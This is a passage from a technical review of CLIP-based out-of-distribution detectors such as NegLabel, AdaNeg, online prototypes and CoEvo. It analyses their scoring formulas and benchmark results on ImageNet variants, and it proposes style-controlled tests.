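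Q(w) = τ P⁺(w) + (1 − τ) P⁻(w)

Nobody has labelled the words, so the detector cannot sample from P⁻ directly. But it can work out the average over P⁻ from the other two. Let a word's weight for an image be exp(similarity/0.01), as in NegLabel's softmax. Then

average weight over P⁻ = (average over Q − τ × average over P⁺) / (1 − τ)

Suppose a photograph of a husky has an average weight of 10 over the whole corpus and 16 over the related words, and τ is 0.5. The average over the true negatives is then (10 − 0.5 × 16)/0.5 = 4.

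To estimate the corpus average, Peng and colleagues use the 12,000 words whose 100 nearest neighbours lie closest to them in CLIP's text space, reasoning that words in dense regions are representative. For the related words, they copy the vectors of the 1,000 known labels and add a little random noise. They set τ to 0.5. Taken literally, this means half the corpus relates to an ImageNet class, which seems high, so τ is better seen as a tuning parameter.

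They split the words into 100 groups of 120 and average the scores of the groups. The score for one group is

[(1 − τ)A/λ] / [(1 − τ)A/λ + M − τA⁺]

where A is the total weight of the known labels, M is the average weight of the words in the group, A⁺ is the average weight of the noisy copies and λ is the number of words in the group.

The subtraction probably contributes little. The noisy copies barely differ from the known labels, so A⁺ is close to A/1,000. Dividing the numerator and denominator by A then leaves M/A as the only quantity that varies between images. NegLabel's score for the same group also depends only on M/A, and both scores fall as M/A rises, so within a group the two formulas rank images almost identically if they use the same words. Averaging over groups can change the order a little, but most of the improvement probably comes from the new choice of words. Peng and colleagues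 found that results were stable over a wide range of τ, which fits this explanation. They did not test their words with the uncorrected formula, which would have separated the two effects.

| Known images | AUROC | FPR95 | AUROC gain over NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 94.52 | 22.37 | +0.31 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 93.51 | 26.67 | +0.43 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 93.90 | 26.09 | +0.31 |
| ImageNet-R | 94.83 | 18.44 | +0.29 |
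| ImageNet-A | 89.09 | 38.74 | +1.15 |

*Debiased negative mining with CLIP ViT-B/16, in percent, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.*

The published FPR95 for ImageNet-Sketch against Places is 68.46%, but this must be a misprint, because the average in the same row implies 38.46%.

The gains are consistent but small. ImageNet-A benefits most but remains by far the hardest of the four variants. The choice of corpus matters more than the correction. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, NegLabel's AUROC on standard ImageNet fell from 94.2% to 89.3%, mainly because it became worse at detecting iNaturalist's plants. Their method reached 90.3% with the same list.

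### AdaNeg: storing test images as examples

Negative labels are chosen before the detector has processed any unknown images. *AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) argues that a fixed list cannot match every kind of unknown image, and lets the detector collect examples as it runs.

AdaNeg keeps a memory with ten slots for each of the 1,000 known and 10,000 negative labels. For each test image, it follows these steps:

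1. It calculates the image's NegLabel score.
2. If the score is at least 0.75, it stores the image's features under the closest known label. If the score is below 0.25, it stores them under the closest negative label. It does not store images with scores in between.
3. If the slots for that label are full, the new image replaces the least confident stored one, provided that the new image is more confident.
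4. For each label, it averages the stored features and the label's text vector into a prototype, giving more weight to features that resemble the current image.
5. It calculates a second score with NegLabel's formula, using the prototypes in place of the text vectors, and adds one tenth of this score to the original one.

With standard ImageNet as the known images, NegLabel's AUROC on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets is 94.9%, and the prototype score alone reaches 96.4%. On near-OOD images the gain is smaller, from 75.2% to 76.0%. Adding the two scores together raises both results slightly.

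AdaNeg sorts images into known and unknown by their NegLabel score alone, so a wrongly stored image cannot change how later ones are sorted. But once the slots for its label are full, it can keep less confident images out, and it also affects the scores AdaNeg gives later images. The small husky in a snowy landscape from the earlier example had a NegLabel score of 0.16, so AdaNeg would store it as an unknown image under "snowfield". Other huskies in the snow would then match that prototype and get lower scores.

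The image also affects its own score, because AdaNeg stores it before building the prototypes. The stored copy matches the image perfectly, so it gets the largest weight. This helps if the NegLabel score was right and makes the error worse if it was wrong.

### Online prototype learning

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, object to using text vectors as class prototypes at all. CLIP's image and text vectors tend to lie in different regions of their shared space, which is called the modality gap. Hu and colleagues prove that the best prototypes for classifying a set of images are combinations of the images' own vectors. The squared distance between a text vector r and the best prototype is therefore at least 2(1 − ‖r_S‖), where r_S is the part of r that lies in the space spanned by the image vectors.

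This bound is of little use for large test sets. CLIP ViT-B/16 vectors have 512 dimensions, so 512 linearly independent image vectors span the whole space. The text vector then lies in their span, so ‖r_S‖ is 1 and the bound is zero. The text vector may still be a poor prototype, but only experiments can show that.

The method uses the text vectors of the 1,000 known and 10,000 negative labels as its initial prototypes and adjusts them as test images arrive. An image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 updates the known prototypes, and one with a score of 0.05 or less updates the negative prototypes. Images with scores in between change neither set.

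No true labels are available, so CLIP's own predictions take their place. Let z be the image's vector and P_y the probability that CLIP's text vectors give to label y. Let q_y be the probability that the current prototypes give to y, using a softmax with a temperature κ of 0.05. The update is a gradient step that brings q closer to P:

w_y ← normalise[w_y + (η/κ)(P_y − q_y) z], with η = 0.1/√c

Here c is the number of confident images of the same kind, known or unknown, that the detector has seen so far. A label's prototype moves towards the image if the prototypes give that label too little probability, and away from it if they give it too much. The score again uses NegLabel's formula, with the updated prototypes in place of the text vectors.

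Because η shrinks as c grows, early images have far more influence than later ones. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the "husky" prototype, and that P is 0.90 and q is 0.02. If this is the first confident known image, the step size is (0.1/0.05) × 0.88 = 1.76, and the similarity rises to 0.91, so the prototype nearly matches the photograph. The similarity would rise to only 0.45 if the photograph were the 100th such image, and to 0.32 if it were the 10,000th. As in AdaNeg, the detector updates its prototypes before it scores the image.

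Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of images. The proof relies on the claim that normalising two vectors never moves them further apart, which is false for short vectors. Even if the result holds, it concerns agreement with CLIP's predictions, which may be wrong.

The negative prototypes seem to account for most of the improvement. With only known labels, learning the prototypes raised the AUROC on standard ImageNet from MCM's 90.8% to 92.1%. With negative labels as well, it raised the AUROC from NegLabel's 94.2% to 97.8%.

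### Results on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A

Hu and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but not ImageNet-V2. They used the same model and unknown sets as Jiang and colleagues.

| Known images | AdaNeg with NegLabel: AUROC | Online prototypes: AUROC | AdaNeg with NegLabel: FPR95 | Online prototypes: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 96.66 | 97.75 | 18.92 | 12.79 |
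| ImageNet-Sketch | 97.46 | 98.39 | 12.76 | 9.72 |
| ImageNet-R | 98.29 | 98.85 | 8.12 | 4.91 |
| ImageNet-A | 91.80 | 96.19 | 35.30 | 20.99 |

*Averages over the four unknown sets, in percent. The published average FPR95 of online prototypes on ImageNet-Sketch is 10.72%, but the four results behind it average 9.72%.*

Online prototypes beat AdaNeg in every row, and by the most on ImageNet-A. AdaNeg's looser cut-offs may explain part of that lead, because they let it store more of the images that NegLabel scores wrongly. On ImageNet-A against Places, AdaNeg's FPR95 is 61.0%, slightly worse than NegLabel's 60.1%, while online prototypes reach 40.5%.

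Both methods do better on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than on standard ImageNet. Comparing standard ImageNet with ImageNet-Sketch is more informative because both sets have 50,000 images of the same 1,000 classes. With the same unknown images, the known share of the stream is also the same, so neither the number of classes nor the mix of known and unknown images can explain the higher result. NegLabel, which doesn't learn from test images, does slightly worse on sketches than on photographs.

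The most obvious explanation is style. The unknown images are all photographs, so prototypes built from images can separate drawings from photographs without recognising any new class. The flipped and rotated copies in ImageNet-Sketch may also help, because once a detector has learned from a drawing, it can easily recognise the mirror image as known.

ImageNet-R also gives the detector more chances to learn the prototype of each known class, because it averages 150 images per class, compared with 50 in standard ImageNet and about 38 in ImageNet-A.

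### Other CLIP-based detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoEvo, which stores test images as AdaNeg does but also changes the list of negative labels during testing. It adds the five unused words closest to an image that looks unknown, or the five words furthest from an image that looks known. When both methods use CLIP ViT-B/16, CoEvo's AUROC on standard ImageNet is 98.0%, slightly higher than the 97.8% for online prototypes. CoEvo's AUROC falls to 95.4% when only the words change and to 97.0% when only the image prototypes do.

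CoEvo selects images to learn from using a score that depends partly on its changing prototypes, so early mistakes can affect later selections. It also sets its own cut-off at the point that divides recent scores into the two most compact groups, and it would make this division even if the stream contained only known images.

Tang and colleagues did not test CoEvo on the ImageNet variants. CoEvo's near-OOD AUROC on OpenOOD is 75.4%, almost the same as NegLabel's 75.2%, while online prototypes reach 85.8%. The methods therefore differ much more on hard unknown classes than on the four usual sets. However, none of these near-OOD tests used shifted images of the known classes.

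Two other methods from 2026 learn new words instead of image prototypes. *Activation Matters* selects negative labels that strongly match test images with confident predictions. *ANTS* stores images that probably belong to unknown classes and uses a multimodal language model to describe them. Words may carry less style information than stored images, although a description can still identify an image as a photograph.

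Other detectors learn their prompts from labelled images before testing. In ImageNet-FS-X, where known and unknown images share the same styles, Noda and colleagues found that these detectors had a larger performance gap between ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R than zero-shot detectors did. Two of these detectors, CoOp and NegPrompt, performed noticeably worse on ImageNet-R. Prompts learned from a few photographs may fit both the classes and the look of photographs. These results are not in the table above because ImageNet-FS-X uses different known classes and unknown images.

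Prompt learning can also be combined with learning during testing. Prompts from a method called LAPT lower the FPR95 of online prototypes on standard ImageNet from 12.8% to 10.2%. Hu and colleagues did not repeat this test on the variants.

### What the stream of test images supplies

AdaNeg, online prototypes and CoEvo learn during testing, so the score they give an image can depend on the other images in the test. A fixed detector's score does not change in this way. The results of the three methods therefore also depend on the order and number of test images and on the share from unknown classes. All the tests of these effects used standard ImageNet as the known set.

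#### Order and number of images

In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues shuffled known and unknown images together. They also tried two extreme orders.

| Order | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 97.75 | 12.79 |
| All known images first | 97.71 | 13.28 |
| All unknown images first | 97.63 | 13.75 |

*Online prototypes on standard ImageNet, in percent.*

The order of the test images hardly affects the results here. AdaNeg's AUROC also varied by less than 0.1 points across three random shuffles, though Zhang and Zhang did not test extreme orders.

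The main results also favour AdaNeg because each run contains only one set of unknown images. AdaNeg starts each run with an empty memory, so it can specialise in plants in one run and textures in the next. Hu and colleagues tested the four sets one after another without resetting the prototypes, and the average AUROC stayed between 97.4% and 97.9% for the four sequences they tried. This shows that online prototypes can cope with a change in the kind of unknown image, but it doesn't show how they perform when plants, scenes and textures are mixed together.

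The known images in each run also share a style. A stream that mixes photographs and sketches could be harder, particularly for AdaNeg, which keeps only the ten most confident images per label. Clear photographs could take all ten places, leaving none for sketches.

AdaNeg needs few test images to adapt. With 500 known images and 400 from SUN, its FPR95 is 10.1%, compared with 20.4% for NegLabel. Using a hundred times as many images lowers it only to 9.5%. The first few scores may still be unreliable. *OODD* (2025), which describes a detector that keeps a queue of probable unknown images, reports that starting with an empty queue usually has little effect on the overall result but can make early scores highly unstable.

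#### When the share of unknown images changes

Zhang and Zhang varied the ratio of known ImageNet photographs to unknown SUN images.

| Known : unknown | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with AdaGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 100 | 22.42 | 21.00 | 20.50 |
| 1 : 10 | 21.11 | 12.49 | 12.22 |
| 1 : 1 | 20.99 | 9.81 | 9.73 |
| 10 : 1 | 20.92 | 15.61 | 12.98 |
| 100 : 1 | 21.48 | 20.71 | 15.61 |
| 1,000 : 1 | 23.69 | 26.28 | 18.43 |

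*FPR95 in percent; lower is better.*

AdaNeg halves NegLabel's error when there are as many known images as unknown ones. The advantage almost disappears at 100 known images per unknown one, and at 1,000 to 1 AdaNeg does worse than NegLabel. Zhang and Zhang traced the problem to wrongly stored images. Suppose that 1% of known images and 80% of unknown images score below 0.25 and are stored as unknown. With equal numbers of each, about 1% of the images stored as unknown are really known. With 1,000 known images for every unknown one, 93% of them are.

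A covariate shift could make this worse. If the shift raised the share of known images scoring below 0.25 from 1% to 5%, about 6% of the images stored as unknown would actually be known, even in a balanced stream. This seems likely on ImageNet-A, where NegLabel gives many known images low scores.

AdaGap, an addition to AdaNeg, adjusts the cut-offs to the estimated mix of known and unknown images. It tracks the share of the latest 10,000 test images that look known. If this share is 90%, AdaNeg stores an image as unknown only when its score is below 0.05 instead of 0.25. AdaGap improves every result in the table, most of all when unknown images are rare. But it estimates this share from the NegLabel score, which a shift can distort. If many known images start to look unknown, AdaGap will underestimate the known share and keep the cut-off too loose.

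Tang and colleagues ran a similar test and found AdaNeg worse than NegLabel when unknown images were 100 times as common as known ones (an FPR95 of 28% compared with 23%). The test had only 100 known images, and all five detectors have whole-number results, which suggests that the percentages are shares of those 100 images rather than of the 10,000 unknown ones. If so, the difference between AdaNeg and NegLabel is only five images, and Tang and colleagues used OpenOOD's FPR95 convention here, although they define the metric the other way. AUROC is therefore safer for comparing these papers.

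The share of unknown images also differs between the ImageNet variants. Zhang and Zhang's SUN results with 50,000 known and 40,000 unknown images match their main results, so they probably used the same mix in their main tests. If Hu and colleagues used the same 40,000 SUN images, the unknown share was 44% for standard ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, 57% for ImageNet-R and 84% for ImageNet-A. Results on ImageNet-A would then reflect both harder known images and a less balanced stream. Repeating the tests with equal numbers of known and unknown images would separate these two effects.

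#### When no unknown image appears

In many uses, a detector might process thousands of known images before an unknown one arrives. AUROC and FPR95 cannot measure performance during that time, because both need unknown images. The relevant measure is the share of known images rejected by a threshold set in advance. The papers on AdaNeg, online prototypes and CoEvo do not report it.

In the closest test, Hu and colleagues ran online prototypes on the whole ImageNet validation set before any unknown image, and the final AUROC fell by only 0.04 points. This suggests that a long run of ordinary photographs does little harm to the ranking. But they calculated the AUROC after the unknown images had arrived and changed the negative prototypes, so the result does not show how many known images a preset threshold would have rejected.

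If AdaGap estimates that all recent images are known, AdaNeg stops storing negative examples. This works only if the estimate is right, but under covariate shift some known images will probably still look unknown.

Online prototypes have no such rule. Their step size for negative prototypes depends on how many images the detector has confidently judged unknown, not on how many it has processed. If the first image to score 0.05 or less is a known image that arrives after 50,000 others, it still gets the largest possible step size. A negative prototype can then move close to a known object, and similar images that follow will get lower scores. Testing this would require a stream of only known images, preferably from ImageNet-A, with a threshold set on standard ImageNet.

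## Unknown classes in the same style as the known ones

AdaNeg and online prototypes may have done better on sketches and renditions than on photographs because they could separate known from unknown images by style. Testing this explanation requires four kinds of test images.

| | Photograph | Sketch or other rendition |
|---|---|---|
| Known class (accept) | Photographed retriever: standard ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A | Sketched retriever: ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
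| Unknown class (reject) | Photographed capacitor: iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | Sketched capacitor: missing from the usual tests |

The usual CLIP tests on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R compare renditions of known classes with photographs of unknown ones, so the two sets differ in both class and style. Choosing harder unknown photographs does not remove the difference in style. *COOkeD* describes near-OOD sets as differing from the known images only in class, but this is true only when the known images are also photographs.

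### How style can lower or raise the AUROC

Suppose, as in the first worked example, that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 2 for photographs of known classes and 0 for those of unknown classes. The next table shows three ways a detector could respond to sketches.

| Effect of the sketch style | Mean score, known sketches | Mean score, unknown sketches | AUROC against unknown photographs | AUROC against unknown sketches |
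|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every score by 1 | 1 | −1 | 76% | 92% |
| Hides half of the evidence for the class | 1 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| Hides half of the evidence, but the detector has learned to add 2 to every sketch | 3 | 2 | 98% | 76% |

The first two rows show fixed detectors that use photographs of known classes as their reference, so they give sketches of known classes more abnormal scores because of their style. Both detectors score 76% on the usual test, but only the first separates known from unknown sketches as well as it separates known from unknown photographs.

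The third row is a hypothesis about detectors that learn from the test stream. If AdaNeg stores mostly sketches as known and mostly photographs as unknown, the two sets differ in style as well as class. A sketch of a capacitor could then match the known examples partly because it is a sketch.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) plotted CLIP's features in *CRoFT* and found that they carry information about an image's style or source, which would make such a shortcut possible. This information also makes known classes in a new style harder to separate from unknown classes.

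The published scores are also consistent with the hypothesis. AdaNeg closes 42% of the gap between NegLabel's AUROC and 100% on standard ImageNet, 60% on ImageNet-Sketch and 69% on ImageNet-R, but only 32% on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs. Online prototypes close 61%, 75%, 79% and 68% of the gap on the same four datasets. Both methods help most where the known and unknown images differ in style. But the larger gains may also arise because ImageNet-R has more images per class to learn from and ImageNet-Sketch contains mirrored copies. Style also cannot explain all of the improvement, because online prototypes clearly beat NegLabel on near-OOD photographs when standard ImageNet is the known set.

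### Sketches of unknown classes as a control

ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so researchers could run the control without collecting any new images. They would treat 500 classes as known and test each detector twice, using the 25,000 sketches of those classes as the known images both times. In the first run, the unknown images would be photographs of the other 500 classes from the standard validation set. In the second run, they would be sketches of those other 500 classes, so only the style of the unknown images would change.

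Both runs should include NegLabel as a baseline, because sketches of unknown objects may be easier or harder for any detector to reject. The style hypothesis predicts that the adaptive detectors' lead over NegLabel shrinks in the second run. If the lead stays the same, the adaptive detectors have probably learned something about the classes. The mirrored and rotated copies should be removed before the runs, since they make both known and unknown sketches easier to learn.

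Researchers could test for the shortcut more directly by adding a few hundred sketches of unknown classes to a stream of known-class sketches and unknown-class photographs. A detector that has learned to treat sketches as known would accept unusually many of the added sketches.

No published study appears to have run either test on AdaNeg, online prototypes or CoEvo.

### Why ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A largely avoid the problem

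ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A contain photographs, as do the usual unknown sets, so a detector cannot use style to tell known images from unknown ones. Some ImageNet-A images come from the same website as the iNaturalist set. AdaNeg and online prototypes both score lower on ImageNet-A than on standard ImageNet, as one would expect when the known images are harder and style does not help.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* points out that even the ordinary test of ImageNet against Places changes class and appearance at once. The usual unknown sets show scenes, surfaces and plants, whereas most ImageNet photographs centre on an object or animal. An adaptive detector could learn to reject wide views of rooms and landscapes, which would raise its AUROC on Places but would not help it reject a close-up of an unknown object such as a capacitor. Unknown objects from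 ImageNet-21K would make a better test.

### What the closest tests of CLIP detectors measure

Several studies take the unknown classes from ImageNet itself, which removes the difference between scenes and objects but not necessarily the difference in style. Zhu and colleagues treated a random 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and tested on images of those classes from all four variants. The unknown images were ImageNet photographs of the remaining 60%. With an energy score, CLIP ViT-B/16 reached an AUROC of 75.6%, and their training method raised this to 87.2% with 16 labelled images per class. Part of that gain could come from handling style better and part from recognising new classes, but the test does not separate the two. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* has the same limitation because its unknown images also come from standard ImageNet.

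Noda and colleagues come closest to the missing control with ImageNet-FS-X, which includes images of both known and unknown classes from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. The methods they test include MCM and NegLabel. ImageNet-X has the same classes but only standard photographs. Both datasets split each group of closely related classes in half, so that, for example, dalmatian is known and Great Pyrenees is unknown.

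| Detector | Photographs only (ImageNet-X) | With shifted images on both sides (ImageNet-FS-X) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 74.3 | 68.8 | −5.5 |
| NegLabel | 72.2 | 68.5 | −3.7 |
| CoOp | 76.6 | 69.4 | −7.2 |
| NegPrompt | 81.0 | 75.1 | −5.8 |

*AUROC in percent. Changes come from the unrounded figures.*

NegLabel led MCM by 18 points when the known classes came from ImageNet-R and the unknown ones were photographs, but here it is slightly behind. It is also behind when both are photographs, so matching the styles cannot be the main reason. Its negative labels probably do little to separate a Great Pyrenees from a dalmatian.

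The figures also do not isolate renditions. ImageNet-R supplies 14,755 of the 50,135 known images and 15,245 of the 49,865 unknown ones, so only 9% of the comparisons behind the AUROC set a known rendition against an unknown one. Another 20% set a known rendition against an unknown image from the other sets, and 22% do the reverse. (The paper lists 987 classes for ImageNet-R, which has only 200, but its image counts add up correctly.)

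Style alone can lower such a pooled result. Suppose MCM's scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and a rendition lowers every score by one standard deviation, whether the class is known or unknown. The AUROC among renditions then stays at 74.3%, but the pooled AUROC falls to 72.6%. With a shift of two standard deviations, the pooled AUROC falls to 68.8%, the published figure. A smaller effect of style could produce the same result if known and unknown classes were also harder to separate among renditions or corrupted images. A separate AUROC for known against unknown ImageNet-R images would distinguish these explanations.

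Noda and colleagues built a third benchmark from wildlife-camera and satellite images. The known and unknown animals come from the same set of camera locations, including some absent from training. NegLabel reached 78.7% on the animals and 53.7% on the satellite images, compared with 76.4% and 52.8% for MCM. There is no separate result for the familiar locations, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the shift lowered the scores.

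### PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet

Researchers in open-set domain generalisation train a model on several styles and test it on known and unknown classes that share a new style. *Open Domain Generalization with Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning* (2021) is an early example. The main datasets are PACS (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes), Office-Home (65 classes of everyday objects in four styles) and DomainNet. *Generalizable Decision Boundaries* (2023) holds out one style at a time for testing and treats the last classes in alphabetical order as unknown.

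PACS has only seven classes, too few for a broad test. *Open Domain Generalization with a Single Network by Regularization Exploiting Pre-trained Features* (2023) uses a split in which person is the only unknown class, so a good result shows only that the model can tell people from the other six classes. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023) adds ten unknown classes from DomainNet and matches them to the known images by style, pairing sketches with sketches and clip art with cartoons. The added images come from a different collection, so their drawing style may still differ somewhat.

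Recent work with CLIP continues this line of research but often reports only averages over the test styles. *OSLoPrompt* (2025) uses the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known and unknown classes. One of its baselines, ODG-CLIP, scores 75.6% on PACS and 54.7% on VLCS, which contains only photographs. The classes and sources matter as much as the style, and neither average shows how much the score drops from photographs to sketches. *The Finer the Better* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate images of unknown classes and trains its prompts with them.

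*Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (2024) collects results on Office-Home that can be used to compare detection of unknown classes in photographs and in drawings. The methods learn from labelled photographs of 25 classes and from unlabelled images in a second style, which include the other 40 classes. The known and unknown images to be told apart share this second style, which in one case is product images that look like photographs and in another is clip art.

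| Method | Product images: accuracy | Product images: unknown accepted | Clip art: accuracy | Clip art: unknown accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA (sum) | 77.9 | 42.0 | 51.4 | 42.1 |
| STA (max) | 77.1 | 44.6 | 49.9 | 38.9 |
| OSBP | 76.3 | 31.4 | 48.0 | 37.0 |
| DAOD | 84.1 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.4 |
| OSLPP | 78.4 | 29.2 | 54.4 | 35.7 |
| ROS | 72.0 | 20.0 | 51.5 | 27.0 |
| Anna | 76.4 | 19.0 | 59.7 | 26.9 |

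*In percent. Accuracy is for known classes. All methods start from labelled everyday photographs and use a ResNet-50.*

Accuracy on the known classes falls by 17 to 28 points with clip art. The share of unknown images accepted rises by 6 to 8 points for OSBP, OSLPP, ROS and Anna, stays the same for one version of STA, and falls for the other version and for DAOD. These shares probably reflect each method's own threshold rather than one set to accept 95% of known images, so the two decreases may only mean that the method rejected more clip art of every class. For OSBP, OSLPP, ROS and Anna, drawings make it harder both to recognise known classes and to reject unknown ones, even though the known and unknown images share the same style.

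Like adaptive CLIP detectors, these methods learn from unlabelled test-style images, but they retrain a network that has seen far fewer styles than CLIP has, so one cannot estimate the size of CLIP's losses from theirs.

### SCONE and learning from mixed data

A detector that learns from unlabelled images can learn to treat a new style as a sign of an unknown class. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) documents this in WOODS, an earlier training method. WOODS uses labelled photographs and a separate unlabelled mixture to train a detector to flag as much of the mixture as possible while accepting about 95% of the labelled images.

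In the main experiment, the labelled images are clean CIFAR-10 photographs. The mixture is 40% clean known images, 50% known images with added noise, and 10% house numbers, which are unknown. WOODS flagged 58.5% of a held-out sample of this mixture. If it caught every house number and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean images, it must also have flagged about 93% of the noisy known images. Its published AUROC was still 99.5%, because that figure compares the house numbers only with clean images.

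The paper's own method, SCONE, requires labelled images to score above the threshold by a wide margin. Noisy images with similar features then tend to pass as well. For two classes, the paper proves that this works if the margin exceeds log 2 + Lδ/2, where δ is the largest distance from a noisy image's features to those of a clean image of its class, and L limits how fast the difference between the two logits can change with distance. With a margin of 10, SCONE flagged 17.3% of the mixture, and accuracy on the noisy images rose from 52.8% to 84.7%, but FPR95 worsened from 2.1% to 10.9%.

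SCONE's known images carry noise and its unknown ones do not, so the experiment has the same flaw as the usual CLIP tests. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends the method to data that change over time. *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* tests the missing condition by splitting CIFAR-10 into known and unknown classes and adding noise to both. Its method classified 88.2% of the noisy known images correctly, compared with 80.1% to 86.8% when the unknown images came from other datasets. The paper gives no detection score for the CIFAR-10 split. Its theoretical analysis finds that matching styles can make unknown classes either easier or harder to separate, depending on how strongly images resemble each other by class and by style.

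WOODS treats noise as a sign of an unknown class because all its labelled examples are clean. On ImageNet-Sketch, AdaNeg could wrongly treat the sketch style as a sign of a known class, because NegLabel gives most of the sketches high scores and AdaNeg stores them as known.

### Adaptive classifiers under matching corruptions

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier's weights on unlabelled test images, and some researchers who study it already apply the same corruptions to known and unknown classes. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) used equal numbers of known and unknown images with the same type of corruption, but measured only accuracy on the known classes.

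*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested four adaptive methods with known images from ImageNet-C and unknown images from corrupted versions of Textures and ImageNet-O, a set of unknown object classes. The methods had trouble balancing accuracy on known classes with detection of unknown ones, and they only partly kept unknown images out of their updates. This makes it more important to test CLIP detectors on unknown classes in the same style as the known ones, since these detectors also select the images they learn from. But corruptions change images less than redrawing them does, and the four methods alter the whole classifier, whereas AdaNeg and online prototypes do not change CLIP's weights.

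Other recent tests still use unknown images that look nothing like the known ones. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses ImageNet-R for the known classes, and random noise, handwritten digits and house numbers as the unknowns. Even without adaptation, the model recognised at least 98.9% of the unknown images as unknown, although it classified only about a quarter of the ImageNet-R images correctly.
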